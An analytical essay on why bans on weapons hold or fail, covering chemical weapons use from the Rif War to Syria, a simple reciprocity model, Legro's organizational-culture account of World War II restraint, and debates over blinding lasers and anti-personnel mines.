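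Members of the Biological and Chemical Weapons Conventions promise never "under any circumstances" to use these weapons, whoever the enemy is and whatever it has done. Most members of the Protocol have since withdrawn their reservations. The gap in the law may help explain the colonial cases, but it can't explain Syria's attacks after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013.

### Morocco, 1921 to 1927

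In the summer of 1921, Berber fighters under Abd el-Krim destroyed a Spanish army at Annual, in the Rif mountains of northern Morocco. *The Rif War* (Daudin, 2023) estimates that Spain lost between 10,000 and 16,000 men. On August 12, three days after the fighters killed a garrison that had surrendered, the Spanish high commissioner said in a telegram that he had always been reluctant to use gas on indigenous people but would now do so "with great delight".

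That December, Spain bought 50,000 liters of chloropicrin, a choking gas, from a French company (Martínez, 2025, *Hidden in plain sight*), and by spring a workshop in Melilla was filling shells with it. Spain later added phosgene and mustard gas, with German help. Daudin dates Spain's gas attacks to the spring of 1924, but The New York Review of Books puts them in 1923 or earlier. Spanish aircraft often bombed places where many civilians lived, and nobody has a reliable count of the dead.

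In 1922 the Riffians tried to buy gas and masks from French agents. The French authorities tolerated this because they wanted Spain and the Riffians to exhaust each other, but the Riffians never acquired a gas arsenal.

Spain faced hardly any legal obstacle. It did not join the Geneva Protocol until 1929, two years after the fighting ended, and the older laws of war covered only conflicts between sovereign states. In *Beyond Bounds*, Chotzen blames this exclusion of non-sovereign peoples for much of the law's failure in Morocco.

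Outsiders did very little. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which had called gas warfare criminal in 1918, asked about the reports from Morocco. The Spanish Red Cross passed on the army's denial, and the committee expressed its "relief" and never raised the allegations in public. The League of Nations declined to get involved unless the Sultan of Morocco, France or Spain asked it to, as *'Rien à ajouter'* explains.

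France joined the war in 1925 and long denied having used gas. Martínez argues that French forces used chloropicrin that April and May, while France was promoting the Protocol in Geneva. The evidence is a May 31 *Chicago Tribune* report and a secret 1927 British document stating that the French had dropped chloropicrin bombs. No French record of the attacks has turned up, so the case is good but not conclusive.

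The French prime minister, Paul Painlevé, was also more hesitant than his commander in Morocco, Marshal Lyautey. Painlevé turned down several requests for mustard gas, and when he finally agreed to send shells, he insisted that Lyautey use them only in legitimate defense. He probably would not have set this condition if he had thought that no rule protected the Riffians.

### Ethiopia and China

Italy invaded Ethiopia in October 1935. Tension had been growing since a border clash the previous December, according to *The use of chemical weapons in the 1935–36 Italo-Ethiopian War* (Grip and Hart, 2009). Italy had prepared mustard gas depots in its neighboring colonies, Eritrea and Somalia. *Proteste inascoltate* (Carnevale, 2023) recounts that when the Ethiopians counterattacked, Marshal Badoglio used the gas in the north and General Graziani used it in the south. Italian aircraft dropped and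 sprayed it on soldiers and villagers, most of whom had no protection.

Italy and Ethiopia both belonged to the Geneva Protocol, so its ban on gas plainly applied. Italy gave two inconsistent excuses. It claimed that the Protocol allowed gas as a reprisal for Ethiopian atrocities. It also said that Ethiopia had shown itself unworthy of the rank of a civilized nation, as Price and Tannenwald quote in Katzenstein's book. The second excuse implies that Italy owed Ethiopia nothing, but a reprisal breaks a rule that otherwise protects the enemy.

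Ethiopia protested to the League from the end of 1935, but the great powers opposed an impartial inquiry. Carnevale attributes their opposition to selfish political motives. Britain and France hoped to keep Italy on their side against Germany. The League did impose economic sanctions, but for the invasion, not the gas. The sanctions left out oil, and the League lifted them in July 1936.

Japan used gas in China from 1937, probably more than a thousand times. It began with tear gas and vomiting agents and later used mustard gas. China could not retaliate in kind on any significant scale. China was a party to the Geneva Protocol, but Japan had signed without ratifying and so was not bound by it. The League of Nations issued a condemnation in general terms in 1938. But in June 1942, President Roosevelt warned that if Japan kept using gas against China, the United States would retaliate in kind.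 By 1944, as American bombers were coming within reach of Japanese cities, the high command in Tokyo was telling its armies to avoid gas.

### From Yemen to Syria

When Egypt intervened in Yemen's civil war in the 1960s, it bombed royalist villages with phosgene and mustard gas, killing perhaps 1,500 people. Egypt had joined the Geneva Protocol, but Yemen had not. According to NTI, the Protocol also implicitly excludes civil wars. Red Cross doctors confirmed the use of gas in 1967. Egypt denied it, and other governments let the matter drop.

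Iraq used mustard gas on Iranian troops from 1983 and nerve agents soon afterwards, causing tens of thousands of casualties. Iran had no chemical weapons when the war began and built only a small capability toward the end. Both states were parties to the Geneva Protocol, which also served as the legal basis for a new UN procedure in 1987 for investigating such attacks. UN experts repeatedly confirmed Iraq's use of gas. The Security Council condemned it but imposed no sanctions, because several members feared an Iranian victory more than Iraq's use of gas.

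In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, and killed between 3,200 and 5,000 people. That July the foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, told Europeans that they could see the matter differently because they lived "on a civilized continent". Aziz was excusing his own government with the idea of civilization that Italy had used to condemn its victim.

The Syrian government's worst chemical attack came on August 21, 2013, when rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit suburbs of Damascus. Ratigan (2019), in *Beyond the Moral Argument*, gives the American government's figure of more than 1,400 dead, over 400 of them children. The rebels there had no comparable weapons. Under threat of American air strikes, Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention and gave up about 1,300 tons of chemicals. It kept some sarin and also used chlorine, which inspectors couldn't remove because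 it has ordinary industrial uses. Attacks became rare after the American, British and French strikes of April 2018, but by then the government had recaptured most of the areas it had been gassing.

Two recent accusations against Russia are less settled. In May 2024 the US State Department accused it of using chloropicrin on Ukrainian soldiers, who have no chemical arsenal to retaliate with. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, later found CS in samples from the front but did not say who had used it. CS is a tear gas that police may use but armies may not use in combat. Dutch and German intelligence services reported in July 2025 that Russia was using both gases widely. Ukraine attributes only a few deaths directly to them, since their main purpose is to drive soldiers out of trenches into the open. Russia denies the charge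 and accuses Ukraine of the same.

In May 2025 the United States concluded that Sudan's government had used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces, and announced sanctions. According to press reports, the weapon was chlorine. The U.S. government published no evidence at the time, and Sudan denies the accusation. The case against Russia is much better documented.

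### Why patience cannot help

Reciprocity restrains a patient government only if the victim can answer a breach. Let T again be the payoff from breaking the ban alone, R the payoff from mutual restraint and δ the weight on the next round. If the victim has no gas and no other way to hurt the attacker, the attacker collects T in every round and not just in the first:

T + δT + δ²T + … = T / (1 − δ)

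An attacker that keeps the ban gets R each round, which is worth R / (1 − δ) in total, where δ is the weight it gives each round relative to the one before. If the enemy cannot reply in kind, an attacker that uses gas gets T each round, worth T / (1 − δ). T is larger than R as long as gas helps at all, so breaking the ban is worth more at any δ below 1. With T = 5, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, violation is worth 50 and restraint 30. Raising δ to 0.99 raises these values to 500 and 300. Patience increases the advantage of violation because a patient attacker also cares more about future gains from gas.

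Somebody else can supply the missing cost. Suppose that outside governments take c from the violator in each later round. Restraint then pays when

R / (1 − δ) ≥ T + δ(T − c) / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to:

**δ ≥ (T − R) / c**

With the same payoffs and c = 4, δ has to be at least 0.5 for the attacker to hold back. But if the attacker expects outsiders to act only half the time, the expected cost falls to 2 and δ would have to be 1. The attacker would then have to value future payoffs as much as present ones, which no government does.

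An attacker's own scruples can also restrain it. If a government feels shame that lowers its payoff by s each time it uses gas, it has no incentive to use gas once s is at least T − R, however short-sighted it is. But a government that regards its victims as uncivilized feels less shame, and outsiders who share this view are less willing to punish it, so both restraints that could replace retaliation are weaker.

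Few victims are as helpless as those in the model. The Riffians held Spanish prisoners, and Iran could fire missiles at Iraqi cities. These means of retaliation did not stop Spain and Iraq from using gas, though they may have limited its use.

### Helpless, excluded or abandoned?

Germany's war against the Soviet Union lets us separate the fear of retaliation from the belief that an enemy is outside the civilized world. German leaders regarded the Soviets as subhuman and let about three million Soviet prisoners of war die, so no feeling of shared civilization was restraining them. But they did not start a gas war in the east, where the Red Army had gas and Churchill had promised to retaliate with British gas if Germany used it. Japan likewise used gas freely in China but hardly at all against the Americans, even though its propaganda also portrayed them as beasts.

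An attacker also does not have to think of its victims as savages. Egypt gassed fellow Arabs, and Syria gassed its own citizens. If "exclusion" is widened to cover other ways these governments might have placed rebels outside the community, it means little more than hatred of the enemy, which is present in most wars.

Exclusion explains the behavior of third parties better. The Red Cross and the League would surely have found it harder to ignore gas attacks on Belgian or Swiss villages. But governments often stayed passive because they needed the attacker, as with Italy in 1936 and Iraq in the 1980s.

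Japan after 1942 and Syria in 2013 are the best evidence that third parties matter. In each case, the attacker gave something up after a strong outsider threatened to act. Neither China nor the Syrian rebels had acquired gas, and their attackers did not respect them any more than before. Iraq, which was condemned but not threatened, used more gas each year. Two cases are limited evidence, however, and Japan was also losing its war by 1944, which may have contributed to its decision.

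Most of these governments also denied what they were doing, at least for a time, so they seem to have expected disapproval but little punishment.

### Wars in which a state held back

Price and Tannenwald list six wars in which armies did not use gas even though they had no reason to fear retaliation in kind: the Spanish Civil War, Korea, France's wars in Indochina and Algeria, Vietnam, and the Soviet war in Afghanistan. If an enemy's inability to retaliate were enough to bring on gas attacks, we would expect armies to have used gas in these wars.

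The historian Christophe Lafaye found that special French units in Algeria gassed fighters and villagers sheltering in caves between 1956 and 1962. France had by then been a party to the Geneva Protocol for thirty years. Lafaye, whose work is the basis for the documentary *Algérie Sections Armes Spéciales* (Billet, 2025), has documented about 440 operations and believes there were between 5,000 and 10,000. The army called its mixture reinforced tear gas, but it contained an arsenic compound and could kill quickly in a closed space.

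Some of the other cases are doubtful too. Martínez counts the Spanish Civil War among the conflicts in which armies used gas, and there are rumors of its use in Afghanistan. American forces in Vietnam used tear gas and herbicides on a huge scale, so Vietnam counts as a case of restraint only if the rule covers lethal gas alone. Secrecy can also hide cases for decades. Small Wars Journal's *Chemical and Biological Warfare during the Rhodesian Bush War* (2025) attributes thousands of guerrilla casualties in the 1970s to a Rhodesian program that scholars have barely studied.

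The United States nevertheless refrained from using lethal gas in Korea and Vietnam, and General Marshall's 1945 proposal to use gas failed. No treaty required this restraint, because the United States did not join the Geneva Protocol until 1975.

Most historians think that Britain did not use gas in Iraq in 1920, although Daudin states that it did. Britain had few scruples about using gas, since its forces had used a new gas device against the Bolsheviks in 1919, as The Trench's *Geneva Protocol at 90* notes. The army shipped tear-gas shells to Iraq and got permission to use them, but found them impractical. The government later stopped work on gas bombs for Iraq because using them so soon after the Washington treaty would have been embarrassing. Practical problems were the main reason for Britain's restraint, but ministers also worried about how gas would look, even in a colonial war against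 people who couldn't reply in kind.

### What the pattern can show

The table sorts the better-documented cases of lethal gas. It leaves out doubtful cases of non-use, as well as Ukraine and Sudan, where the facts are disputed.

| | Used gas | Did not use gas |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Enemy could reply in kind** | Germany against Britain and France, 1915 | Germany against Britain and the Soviet Union, 1939–45; Japan against the United States, with minor exceptions; Iraq against the American-led coalition, 1991 |
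| **Enemy could not reply in kind** | Spain and probably France in the Rif; Italy in Ethiopia; Japan in China; Egypt in Yemen; France in Algeria; Iraq against Iran and the Kurds; Syria | Britain in Iraq, 1920; France in Indochina; the United States in Korea and Vietnam |

No box is empty, which is enough to refute any simple law. Armies have gassed enemies who could reply and spared enemies who couldn't.

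The two boxes on the left do not show whether fear of retaliation restrains states, even though one-sided uses far outnumber the others, because states with gas have also fought many more wars against enemies without it. If they had fought fifty such wars and five against enemies with gas, and used gas in a fifth of each, there would be ten one-sided uses and one against an enemy able to reply, even if fear of retaliation had made no difference.

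Finding the real rates would require a list of every war in which a state had gas and a chance to use it, including those in which nobody considered using it. The boxes on the right hold only wars that scholars noticed because gas might have been used. Some placements are also debatable, since Germany's enemies in 1915 could not reply in kind at once and Iran had some chemical weapons by 1988. Morrow and Jo's data include wars without gas but cover only wars between states, so they omit the Rif, Yemen, Algeria, the Kurds and Syria.

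## Do armed forces' own habits decide which prohibitions are kept?

When Britain and Germany went to war in 1939, both had submarines, bombers and gas, and both had accepted limits on using them. The limit on submarines collapsed within weeks and the one on bombing cities lasted until the following summer, but neither country used gas against the other. Both could retaliate in kind with all three weapons, so that ability alone cannot explain the difference. Legro (1994), in *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II*, looks for the explanation within the armed services.

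### Three rules that should have fared differently

The submarine rule had a firm legal basis in the London Protocol of 1936, which Britain and Germany both accepted. It forbade submarines to sink merchant or passenger ships without first providing for the safety of the people on board. Diplomats never agreed on a treaty about bombing, and the two governments had only an understanding, reached at the start of the war, that they would spare undefended civilians and cities. The Geneva Protocol covered gas.

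The submarine rule was the first to fail, even though it was better established than the understanding on bombing. The idea that the best-established rules last longest correctly predicts only that the ban on gas would hold.

Strategic calculation explains the outcomes little better. Hitler wanted restraint at sea because unrestricted submarine attacks had helped bring the United States into the First World War. Germany also had only 26 ocean-going submarines, and their commander, Karl Dönitz, thought he needed 300, so it had little to gain from breaking the rule at once. No single air raid could do decisive damage either. Gas, by contrast, worked best as a surprise, so each side had a reason to use it first. Anyone considering only the advantage of striking first would have expected restraint with submarines and bombers and escalation with gas, almost the opposite of what happened.

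### How a service's beliefs become a state's choice

Legro's alternative explanation is organizational culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the best way to fight. An older theory holds that all military organizations want autonomy, prefer to attack, and use whatever weapons they have once a war begins. Legro, by contrast, expects two services with the same structure and equipment to behave differently if their beliefs about how to fight differ.

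These beliefs take effect long before a war. The service promotes officers who share them and buys equipment that suits them. After some years, the favored way of fighting looks better than the neglected ones because the service has practiced it. When war comes, political leaders depend on the service for advice and have little time to change its plans, so they choose among the options it has prepared.

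Beliefs also affect how officers interpret accidental violations. If the enemy breaks a rule by mistake, a service that favors the forbidden weapon will tend to call the attack deliberate, publicize it and ask permission to retaliate, while a service that dislikes the weapon will tend to accept that it was a mistake and avoid publicizing it.

Legro studies a service's culture through its doctrine, training, planning papers, exercises and internal correspondence, much of it from before the fighting, so that he doesn't infer the culture from the conduct it is supposed to explain. He also uses memoirs, which are riskier evidence because the officers who wrote them knew how the war had gone.

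### Submarines

Dönitz had revived the First World War doctrine of attacking enemy trade and trained his captains never to miss an opportunity. Their training included so little about the submarine rules that the navy had to explain them to the captains just before the Second World War.

On September 3, 1939, the day Britain declared war, a U-boat captain named Lemp torpedoed the British passenger liner *Athenia* off Ireland, killing 112 people. His orders were to respect the rules, and Dönitz had repeated them that day. Lemp said he mistook the liner for an armed cruiser because it was zigzagging without lights. According to Legro, the ship was lit and not zigzagging, the evening was clear, and the U-boat had come very close. Hitler refused to believe that a German submarine was responsible, but Dönitz, who had trained the captains, thought it quite possible.

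Britain called the sinking deliberate and took defensive measures, some of which violated at least the spirit of the Protocol. U-boat officers then cited those measures when they asked for the restrictions to be lifted. By October Germany was attacking British merchant ships largely without restriction.

The Royal Navy thought battleships decided wars at sea and regarded the submarine as a weapon for weaker powers. It trained submarine crews to scout and to attack warships. In December 1939 the submarine *Salmon* sighted the German liner *Bremen* at 2,000 yards. It could have fired from under water, but it surfaced and ordered the liner to stop, as the law required. A German aircraft then drove the submarine away.

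Not all of this contrast points to culture. The *Salmon*'s captain wrote that he considered himself bound by international law, which is at least as good evidence for the norm as for naval habit. Some German "accidents" may also have been deliberate. On September 22 a German naval staff officer suggested quietly letting captains sink darkened ships if they wrote in their logs that they had mistaken the ships for warships. Dönitz later testified that the navy never forwarded the proposal, but it still shows the navy looking for ways around a rule that its political leaders wanted to keep.

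### Cities

In air warfare, Britain's service was the one that favored the forbidden practice. Hugh Trenchard, who led the Royal Air Force (RAF) for most of the 1920s, said that bombing's effect on morale was twenty times its physical effect. He kept on officers who agreed with him, and new staff and cadet colleges spread the doctrine. The German air force, the Luftwaffe, put destroying enemy air power first, then supporting the army and navy, and only then anything like strategic bombing, meaning attacks on the enemy's industry and cities. It also required its heavy bombers to be able to dive, which made them worse at long-range raids.

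On the night of May 11, 1940, British bombers attacked Mönchengladbach in western Germany, possibly without authorization. The British government approved a wider campaign four days later. Germany did not retaliate, although it had said its restraint depended on Britain's. Hitler reportedly assumed that someone had lost self-control during the battle for France, or that the RAF had acted on its own.

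Churchill reacted very differently to the stray German raid on London that August, sending bombers to Berlin the next night. Legro doubts that he was simply misled. The raid involved only twelve aircraft, which had been aiming for factories and refineries about twenty miles away, and it killed four people. In July, Churchill had already asked about bombing Berlin and set September 1 as a planning date. The British may even have learned from intercepted messages that Hitler had forbidden attacks on London, though that claim rests on one uncorroborated interview.

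As late as May 7, 1940, Churchill opposed unrestricted bombing because he thought Germany had the stronger air force. By July 8 he saw no way to win without "an absolutely devastating, exterminating attack" by heavy bombers. In between, he had become prime minister and begun hearing the RAF's advice, including intelligence reports that exaggerated the damage to German morale. Legro concludes that Churchill adopted the air force's beliefs.

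But in the same two months France had fallen and Britain had lost its army's foothold on the continent, so a prime minister might have reached the same conclusion without the air force's influence. Legro replies that Britain could have used its aircraft against the invasion preparations or in the battle at sea. His better argument is that bombing was the attack Britain was most ready to make because the RAF had spent two decades preparing for it.

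### Gas accidents that nobody used

Threats of retaliation did much to prevent the use of gas in Europe during the Second World War, but Legro adds that neither the British nor the German army wanted to use it. British officers resented the civilian chemists who had interfered in the First World War, and traditional regiments looked down on technical specialists. The German army planned to win by rapid movement, and gas would have strained its supply lines and slowed its advance. The RAF didn't want gas to take money or bomb loads from explosives and incendiaries.

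Both sides passed up pretexts for starting a gas war. During the German invasion of Poland, Polish defenders used mustard gas at a bridge near Jasło and killed several Germans. The German army correctly assumed that the Polish high command had not ordered the attack, and General Franz Halder stopped the Foreign Ministry from using it as propaganda. In the summer of 1941, German units reported five Soviet gas attacks. Twelve soldiers had mustard gas wounds, but the army conceded only that the Soviets might have dropped a single bomb. At Anzio, in Italy, a German shell hit an Allied chemical store and gas drifted toward the German lines. The Allied commander told his German counterpart that it was an accident, and the German commander believed him.

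An army that merely feared gas would have behaved in much the same way. In 1942 the British army ignored good evidence that Japan was using gas in China because it feared a gas war could spread to India. Legro argues that more than fear was involved, since the British chiefs of staff still refused to accept such evidence in 1944, when India was no longer in danger. But that is only one episode, and the British plan to gas German troops on the beaches in 1940 shows that an army could dislike gas and still intend to use it in an emergency.

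### Seven out of seven

Legro rates how well four explanations fit seven episodes: the *Athenia*, *Oxley* and *Bremen* cases, and each country's conduct in bombing and in gas warfare. "Friction" is the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz's idea that war is so confusing that accidents happen at random.

| Explanation | When it expects unintended escalation | Right | Wrong | No clear prediction |
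| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Friction | When fighting is intense, complex and confused | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security dilemma | When each side fears the other will gain by striking first | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Traditional organization theory | Whenever a service has practiced using the weapon | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| Organizational culture | When the weapon suits the service's idea of war | 7 | 0 | 0 |

The perfect score is somewhat suspect because Legro chose the episodes, judged the cultures and decided what each rival theory would predict. The sinking of the *Oxley* broke no prohibition, so counting it as a success is generous. His reading of the Luftwaffe is also open to dispute, since the historian Williamson Murray thinks it did emphasize strategic bombing. The table also leaves out fear of retaliation in kind, the most serious rival explanation in the gas cases, which would have predicted both correctly.

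The table also ends too early to show later violations. Britain dropped its own restrictions on submarine attacks in the spring of 1940, despite the Royal Navy's low opinion of that kind of warfare. The Luftwaffe began bombing London deliberately in September. It had already bombed Warsaw and Rotterdam, and historians still argue over whether those counted as defended cities. So culture explains which side broke a rule first better than it explains whether the rule survived. After one side had broken it, the other followed, whatever its officers had believed before the war. On this reading, the ban on gas lasted because the services on both sides disliked the weapon, so neither used it first.

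The United States is a harder case for the theory. Legro says that its navy, like Britain's, neglected the submarine between the wars. Yet the navy ordered unrestricted submarine warfare against Japan within hours of the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The attack evidently outweighed much of the navy's tradition.

### Beliefs or circumstances?

A skeptic might say that these cultures merely reflected what each country needed and could do. Britain lived on seaborne trade, so its admirals had good reason to belittle a weapon that threatened that trade. Germany was less vulnerable at sea and had an obvious target in British shipping.

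Legro responds that neither the British nor the German navy was simply making the best use of what it had. Until the late 1930s the Royal Navy expected its main opponent to be Japan, an island country dependent on shipping. Britain could not afford enough battleships to fight Japan in the Pacific, and submarines would have been a cheap way to blockade it, but the navy never seriously considered using them for that. Its beliefs also distorted its view of the facts. It trusted its sonar to find enemy submarines and didn't test the equipment thoroughly enough to discover the flaws. In Germany, Dönitz built an aggressive doctrine for a submarine force far too small to carry it out.

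Circumstances can change a military's culture. German officers were skeptical of gas before 1915 and agreed to try it only because they hoped it would break the stalemate in the trenches. Gas failed to do so and hindered the mobile warfare they preferred, so they liked it even less after the war. Law and stigma may have affected armies too, if Price and Tannenwald are right that moral and legal opposition kept gas from becoming a standard weapon. In that case, Legro's account identifies the immediate cause of restraint, but the norm contributed to it.

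### Can a doctrine create the norm?

Influence may also run from a service's preferences to the norm. Goddard and Larkin (2023), in *'The most humane of all weapons'*, argue that the American air force committed itself to precise bombing first and then adopted the norm of discrimination, the rule that armed forces must not intentionally target civilians, to justify it. In the usual account, the norm grew stronger and pushed the air force toward precision.

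A study that coded the moral arguments in 79 newspaper and law journal articles from 1922 to 1935 found two camps of almost equal size, and nobody could have known in 1925 which would win. One camp wanted to limit or ban bombing because it killed civilians. It included army and navy officers who wanted to keep the air force subordinate. The other camp, led by General William "Billy" Mitchell, thought attacking civilians was the humane choice because terror would end wars quickly or deter them altogether.

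American air officers wanted a mission of their own, but the army insisted that they support its ground forces. In the early 1930s instructors at the Air Corps Tactical School in Alabama worked out a theory that satisfied both. Bombers would paralyze the enemy's war economy by hitting a few vital points, such as oil plants and railway hubs. The long-range B-17 bomber and new bombsights, which the navy had sponsored for attacking ships, made this seem possible. The officers then adopted their critics' moral language. Some meant it, but Major Harold George told a federal commission in 1934 that he preferred industrial targets because hitting them would produce better results, not because attacking civilians was inhumane. By the late 1930s almost no one in the American debate still argued for terror bombing.

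The dates don't fit this account neatly. The school gave its theory first place in 1934, but the B-17 did not fly until July 1935. The officers seem to have wanted precision before they had the aircraft for it, so ambition is a more likely starting point than technology.

Whatever its origin, the norm became part of how air force leaders saw their service. General Carl Spaatz complained privately that the British wanted the Americans "tarred with the morale bombing aftermath". General Ira Eaker did not want them to be condemned later for "throwing the strategic bomber at the man on the street". The Americans kept up daylight raids despite heavy losses. At Schweinfurt, German defenses shot down or damaged 198 of the 291 bombers sent. Goddard and Larkin think the service could have reduced such losses by adopting British area bombing, which mostly took place at night. Their point is fair, but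 daylight raids also served a military purpose by forcing German fighters to come up and fight.

The norm did much less to protect people on the ground. When the air force adopted it, it changed the test from whether civilians died to whether the bombers were aiming at a military target. Bombing was so inaccurate that one commander estimated it would take more than 120 bombers and 1,000 bombs to get nine hits on a canal lock. Hitting a target therefore required huge formations, which affected a town much as a terror raid would. When American bombers killed about 100,000 people in Tokyo in one night in March 1945, the air force still described its targets as industrial.

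This supports Legro's view that a service's beliefs matter in their own right. The RAF and the American air force both fought Germany from Britain, yet they justified and conducted their bombing differently. But it also shows that a service can embrace a norm while interpreting away much of its content. If armed forces define what counts as compliance, they may faithfully keep a rule for decades even though it protects hardly anyone.

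### Which bans are safest?

On Legro's account, a ban is most likely to hold when no service on either side has built its identity around the weapon. Only small technical departments handled gas, and the rest of the army regarded them as a nuisance. By contrast, the U-boat arm had its own commander, doctrine and heroes. This is a reason to ban a weapon early, before officers' careers depend on it, as governments did with blinding lasers in 1995. The account also implies that a ban can weaken without any change in law or public opinion if a service reorganizes itself around the forbidden weapon.

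Legro wants civilian experts, with authority from the top of government, to examine operational plans and the beliefs behind them. He admits this is difficult, since political appointees who spend four years in Washington sometimes struggle to get even explicit orders obeyed.

Nuclear weapons are the obvious exception. For much of the Cold War the US Air Force's Strategic Air Command existed mainly to deliver them, but it never used one in war. Legro's reasoning helps explain why, since he expects services to have the most influence when they alone understand the weapon and leaders have little time to decide. American presidents kept the decision to use nuclear weapons for themselves, and in Korea and Vietnam they had months to consider it. Lemp, by contrast, was at sea on the first evening of the Second World War and could break the submarine rule without asking anyone.

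## Do states give up only weapons they do not need?

Legro argues that the British and German armies of 1939 disliked gas out of habit. A simpler explanation is that they correctly judged it to be of little military use. Skeptics about norms think a ban lasts only where the weapon adds little to what armies already have. On their view, moral condemnation is a by-product, since a government can easily condemn a weapon it doesn't want.

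### Gas against modern armies

The historian Bret Devereaux makes this case in *Why Don't We Use Chemical Weapons Anymore?* (ACOUP, 2020). He compares gas with airship bombers, which armies gave up because they didn't work. Against a well-equipped enemy, an army usually does better to fire a ton of high explosive than a ton of gas. A good gas mask costs about $270 and a protective suit about $200, less than the soldier's rifle, but nothing a soldier can carry will stop a large bomb.

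Gas is also effective only in large quantities. In 1995 a Japanese cult released about five liters of the nerve agent sarin in the crowded Tokyo subway, in nearly ideal conditions, but killed only about a dozen people. On a battlefield an army would need tons of sarin, which is expensive and doesn't keep well. Mustard gas is cheaper and keeps longer, but it lingers on the ground and obstructs the army that fired it. This matters because the best armies now survive by hiding, spreading out and moving fast, which Devereaux, following the political scientist Stephen Biddle, calls the modern system.

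Gas works better against armies that stay in fixed positions and have many soldiers who lack masks or haven't practiced putting them on. Iraq used gas in the 1980s against massed Iranian infantry, some of whom reportedly lacked even rifles. In Syria, the government's alternative to gas was often a barrel of explosives and scrap metal dropped from an aircraft. A modern army has better ways than gas to beat such opponents. In 1991, the American-led coalition lost 292 soldiers in combat and killed more than 25,000 Iraqis without using gas.

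In the earlier model of reciprocity, T was the payoff from breaking a ban alone and R the payoff from mutual restraint. Devereaux in effect argues that when modern armies fight each other, T is no larger than R for gas. If so, a state gains nothing by breaking the ban, and neither patience nor shame is needed to explain its restraint.

Devereaux's best evidence is that the United States and Russia both agreed to destroy their gas but have refused to give up land mines, cluster munitions or nuclear weapons. The United States finished destroying its gas in 2023. It would be odd for moral principle to move the two countries only in the case of gas. Devereaux concludes that campaigners can ban a weapon only once the great powers have stopped needing it, and that gas would return if chemists found an agent that defeats masks and suits.

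The argument is weakest for enemies underground, where gas can reach people whom explosives often cannot. Marshall's 1945 proposal, the 1953 American plan to drive Chinese soldiers out of their dugouts with mustard gas, and the French operations in Algerian caves all came from armies with good conventional weapons. Devereaux also thinks both superpowers looked for a use for gas throughout the Cold War and concluded there was none. But American officers had evidently not settled the question, because the US Army resumed making nerve gas shells in 1987 after an eighteen-year pause.

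### What armies gave up with blinding lasers

The ban on blinding lasers looks like a harder case for skeptics, because governments adopted it before the weapon had a track record in war. By early 1995, two models were close to sale. The American one fitted on an M16 rifle and could permanently blind a person up to a kilometer away. In a leaflet at an arms fair, the Chinese company Norinco promised that the other would "injure or dizzy" the eyes of enemy soldiers.

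In *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons*, Doswald-Beck (1996) describes the negotiations as a Red Cross lawyer who followed them closely. Armies already used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and their governments were careful to protect those uses. Britain warned that an early draft would force it to restrict ordinary lasers and so make its other weapons less accurate. The final text prohibits only lasers designed to cause permanent blindness as a combat function. It exempts blindness that other lasers cause incidentally, even when soldiers aim them at optical equipment. Doswald-Beck argues that this exception can't cover firing at binoculars, since the beam does nothing to the binoculars and blinds whoever is holding them. Ten states wanted to ban production too, but four objected that this would require verification.

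The Pentagon canceled the rifle laser in October 1995, and Norinco appears to have withdrawn its device. Crootof (2015) argues in *Why the Prohibition on Permanently Blinding Lasers is Poor Precedent* that the ban has held because it took so little from states. Troops can often get the same result with dazzlers, which are lasers that blind people temporarily. American forces used them in Iraq. The ban also does not stop states from using lasers to kill people.

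Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* credits the ban on blinding lasers more to moral revulsion and fear that the weapon would spread. A blinding laser would have cost about as much as a rifle, and experts at a 1991 Red Cross meeting expected rich countries to keep their lead for 20 or 30 years at most. Military planners could therefore prefer that nobody have the weapon rather than everybody. But Human Rights Watch also concedes that blinding lasers "would not have been a groundbreaking addition to warfare".

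Some soldiers did want blinding lasers. Human Rights Watch reported in 1995 that the United States had sent two laser systems to the 1991 Gulf War, though nobody used them, and that the Marine Corps had a formal requirement for a laser weapon. The US government dropped its opposition to a ban only after a public campaign, a letter from 51 members of Congress and a high-level review at the Pentagon. It seems that some officers thought the weapon was useful, but the Pentagon did not value it enough to keep defending it.

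The 1899 ban on gas shells also came before the weapon existed, but generals still tried gas once they faced a stalemate in the trenches, and no army has yet needed blinding lasers that badly.

### Are land mines still worth having?

Most people arguing about the military value of land mines have a position on the treaty to defend. In November 2025, as five European members were leaving the treaty, Tollefsen and Evans (2025) argued in *Do anti-personnel mines still have military utility in modern warfare*, a paper for the International Committee of the Red Cross, that the weapon is obsolete. Armies once used anti-personnel mines to steer attackers toward their guns, to keep them from clearing anti-vehicle mines, and to guard places that sentries couldn't watch. Drones and sensors can now watch those places, and commanders can redirect guided weapons as the fighting moves. A minefield stays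 in place, and attackers can blast a path through it.

Mines can also hurt the army that lays them. Australian forces laid an 11-kilometer mine barrier in South Vietnam, and between 1967 and 1971 its mines killed 55 Australian soldiers and wounded about 250, roughly a tenth of Australia's casualties in the war. According to the ICRC's *Anti-personnel mines* (2025), even professional armies have rarely managed to mark and map their minefields as doctrine and law require.

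Two of Tollefsen and Evans's arguments are weak. They cite Russian and Norwegian analyses of the first 1,000 days of the full-scale war in Ukraine, which offer no significant evidence that anti-personnel mines brought a measurable advantage. But they add that reports rarely distinguish these mines from anti-vehicle ones, so an advantage would have been hard to detect. They also compare a $2,000 surveillance system with an American artillery shell that scatters mines and would cost about $13,500 today, even though a simple buried mine costs a few dollars.

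Verdirame, Grant and colleagues (2025) make the opposite case in *The Ottawa Treaty and Convention on Cluster Munitions*, written for Policy Exchange, a British think tank that wants Britain to leave both treaties. They call anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions "extremely effective". They argue that Russian troops rebuilt their defenses during Ukraine's summer 2023 offensive by laying new mines from a distance. Both armies use mines to force attackers into places where artillery and drones can hit them. They don't isolate the effect of anti-personnel mines either, because they credit the defenders' success to mines, drones and artillery together.

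The main disagreement is whether drones replace mines or make them more valuable. Tollefsen and Evans see drones as a substitute that can close off ground without contaminating it for decades. Verdirame and colleagues see the two as working together, with mines slowing attackers and drones then killing them. The fighting in 2023 suggests that Verdirame and colleagues are closer to the truth for an army defending a long, static front, although they expect a war between Russia and NATO to move much faster.

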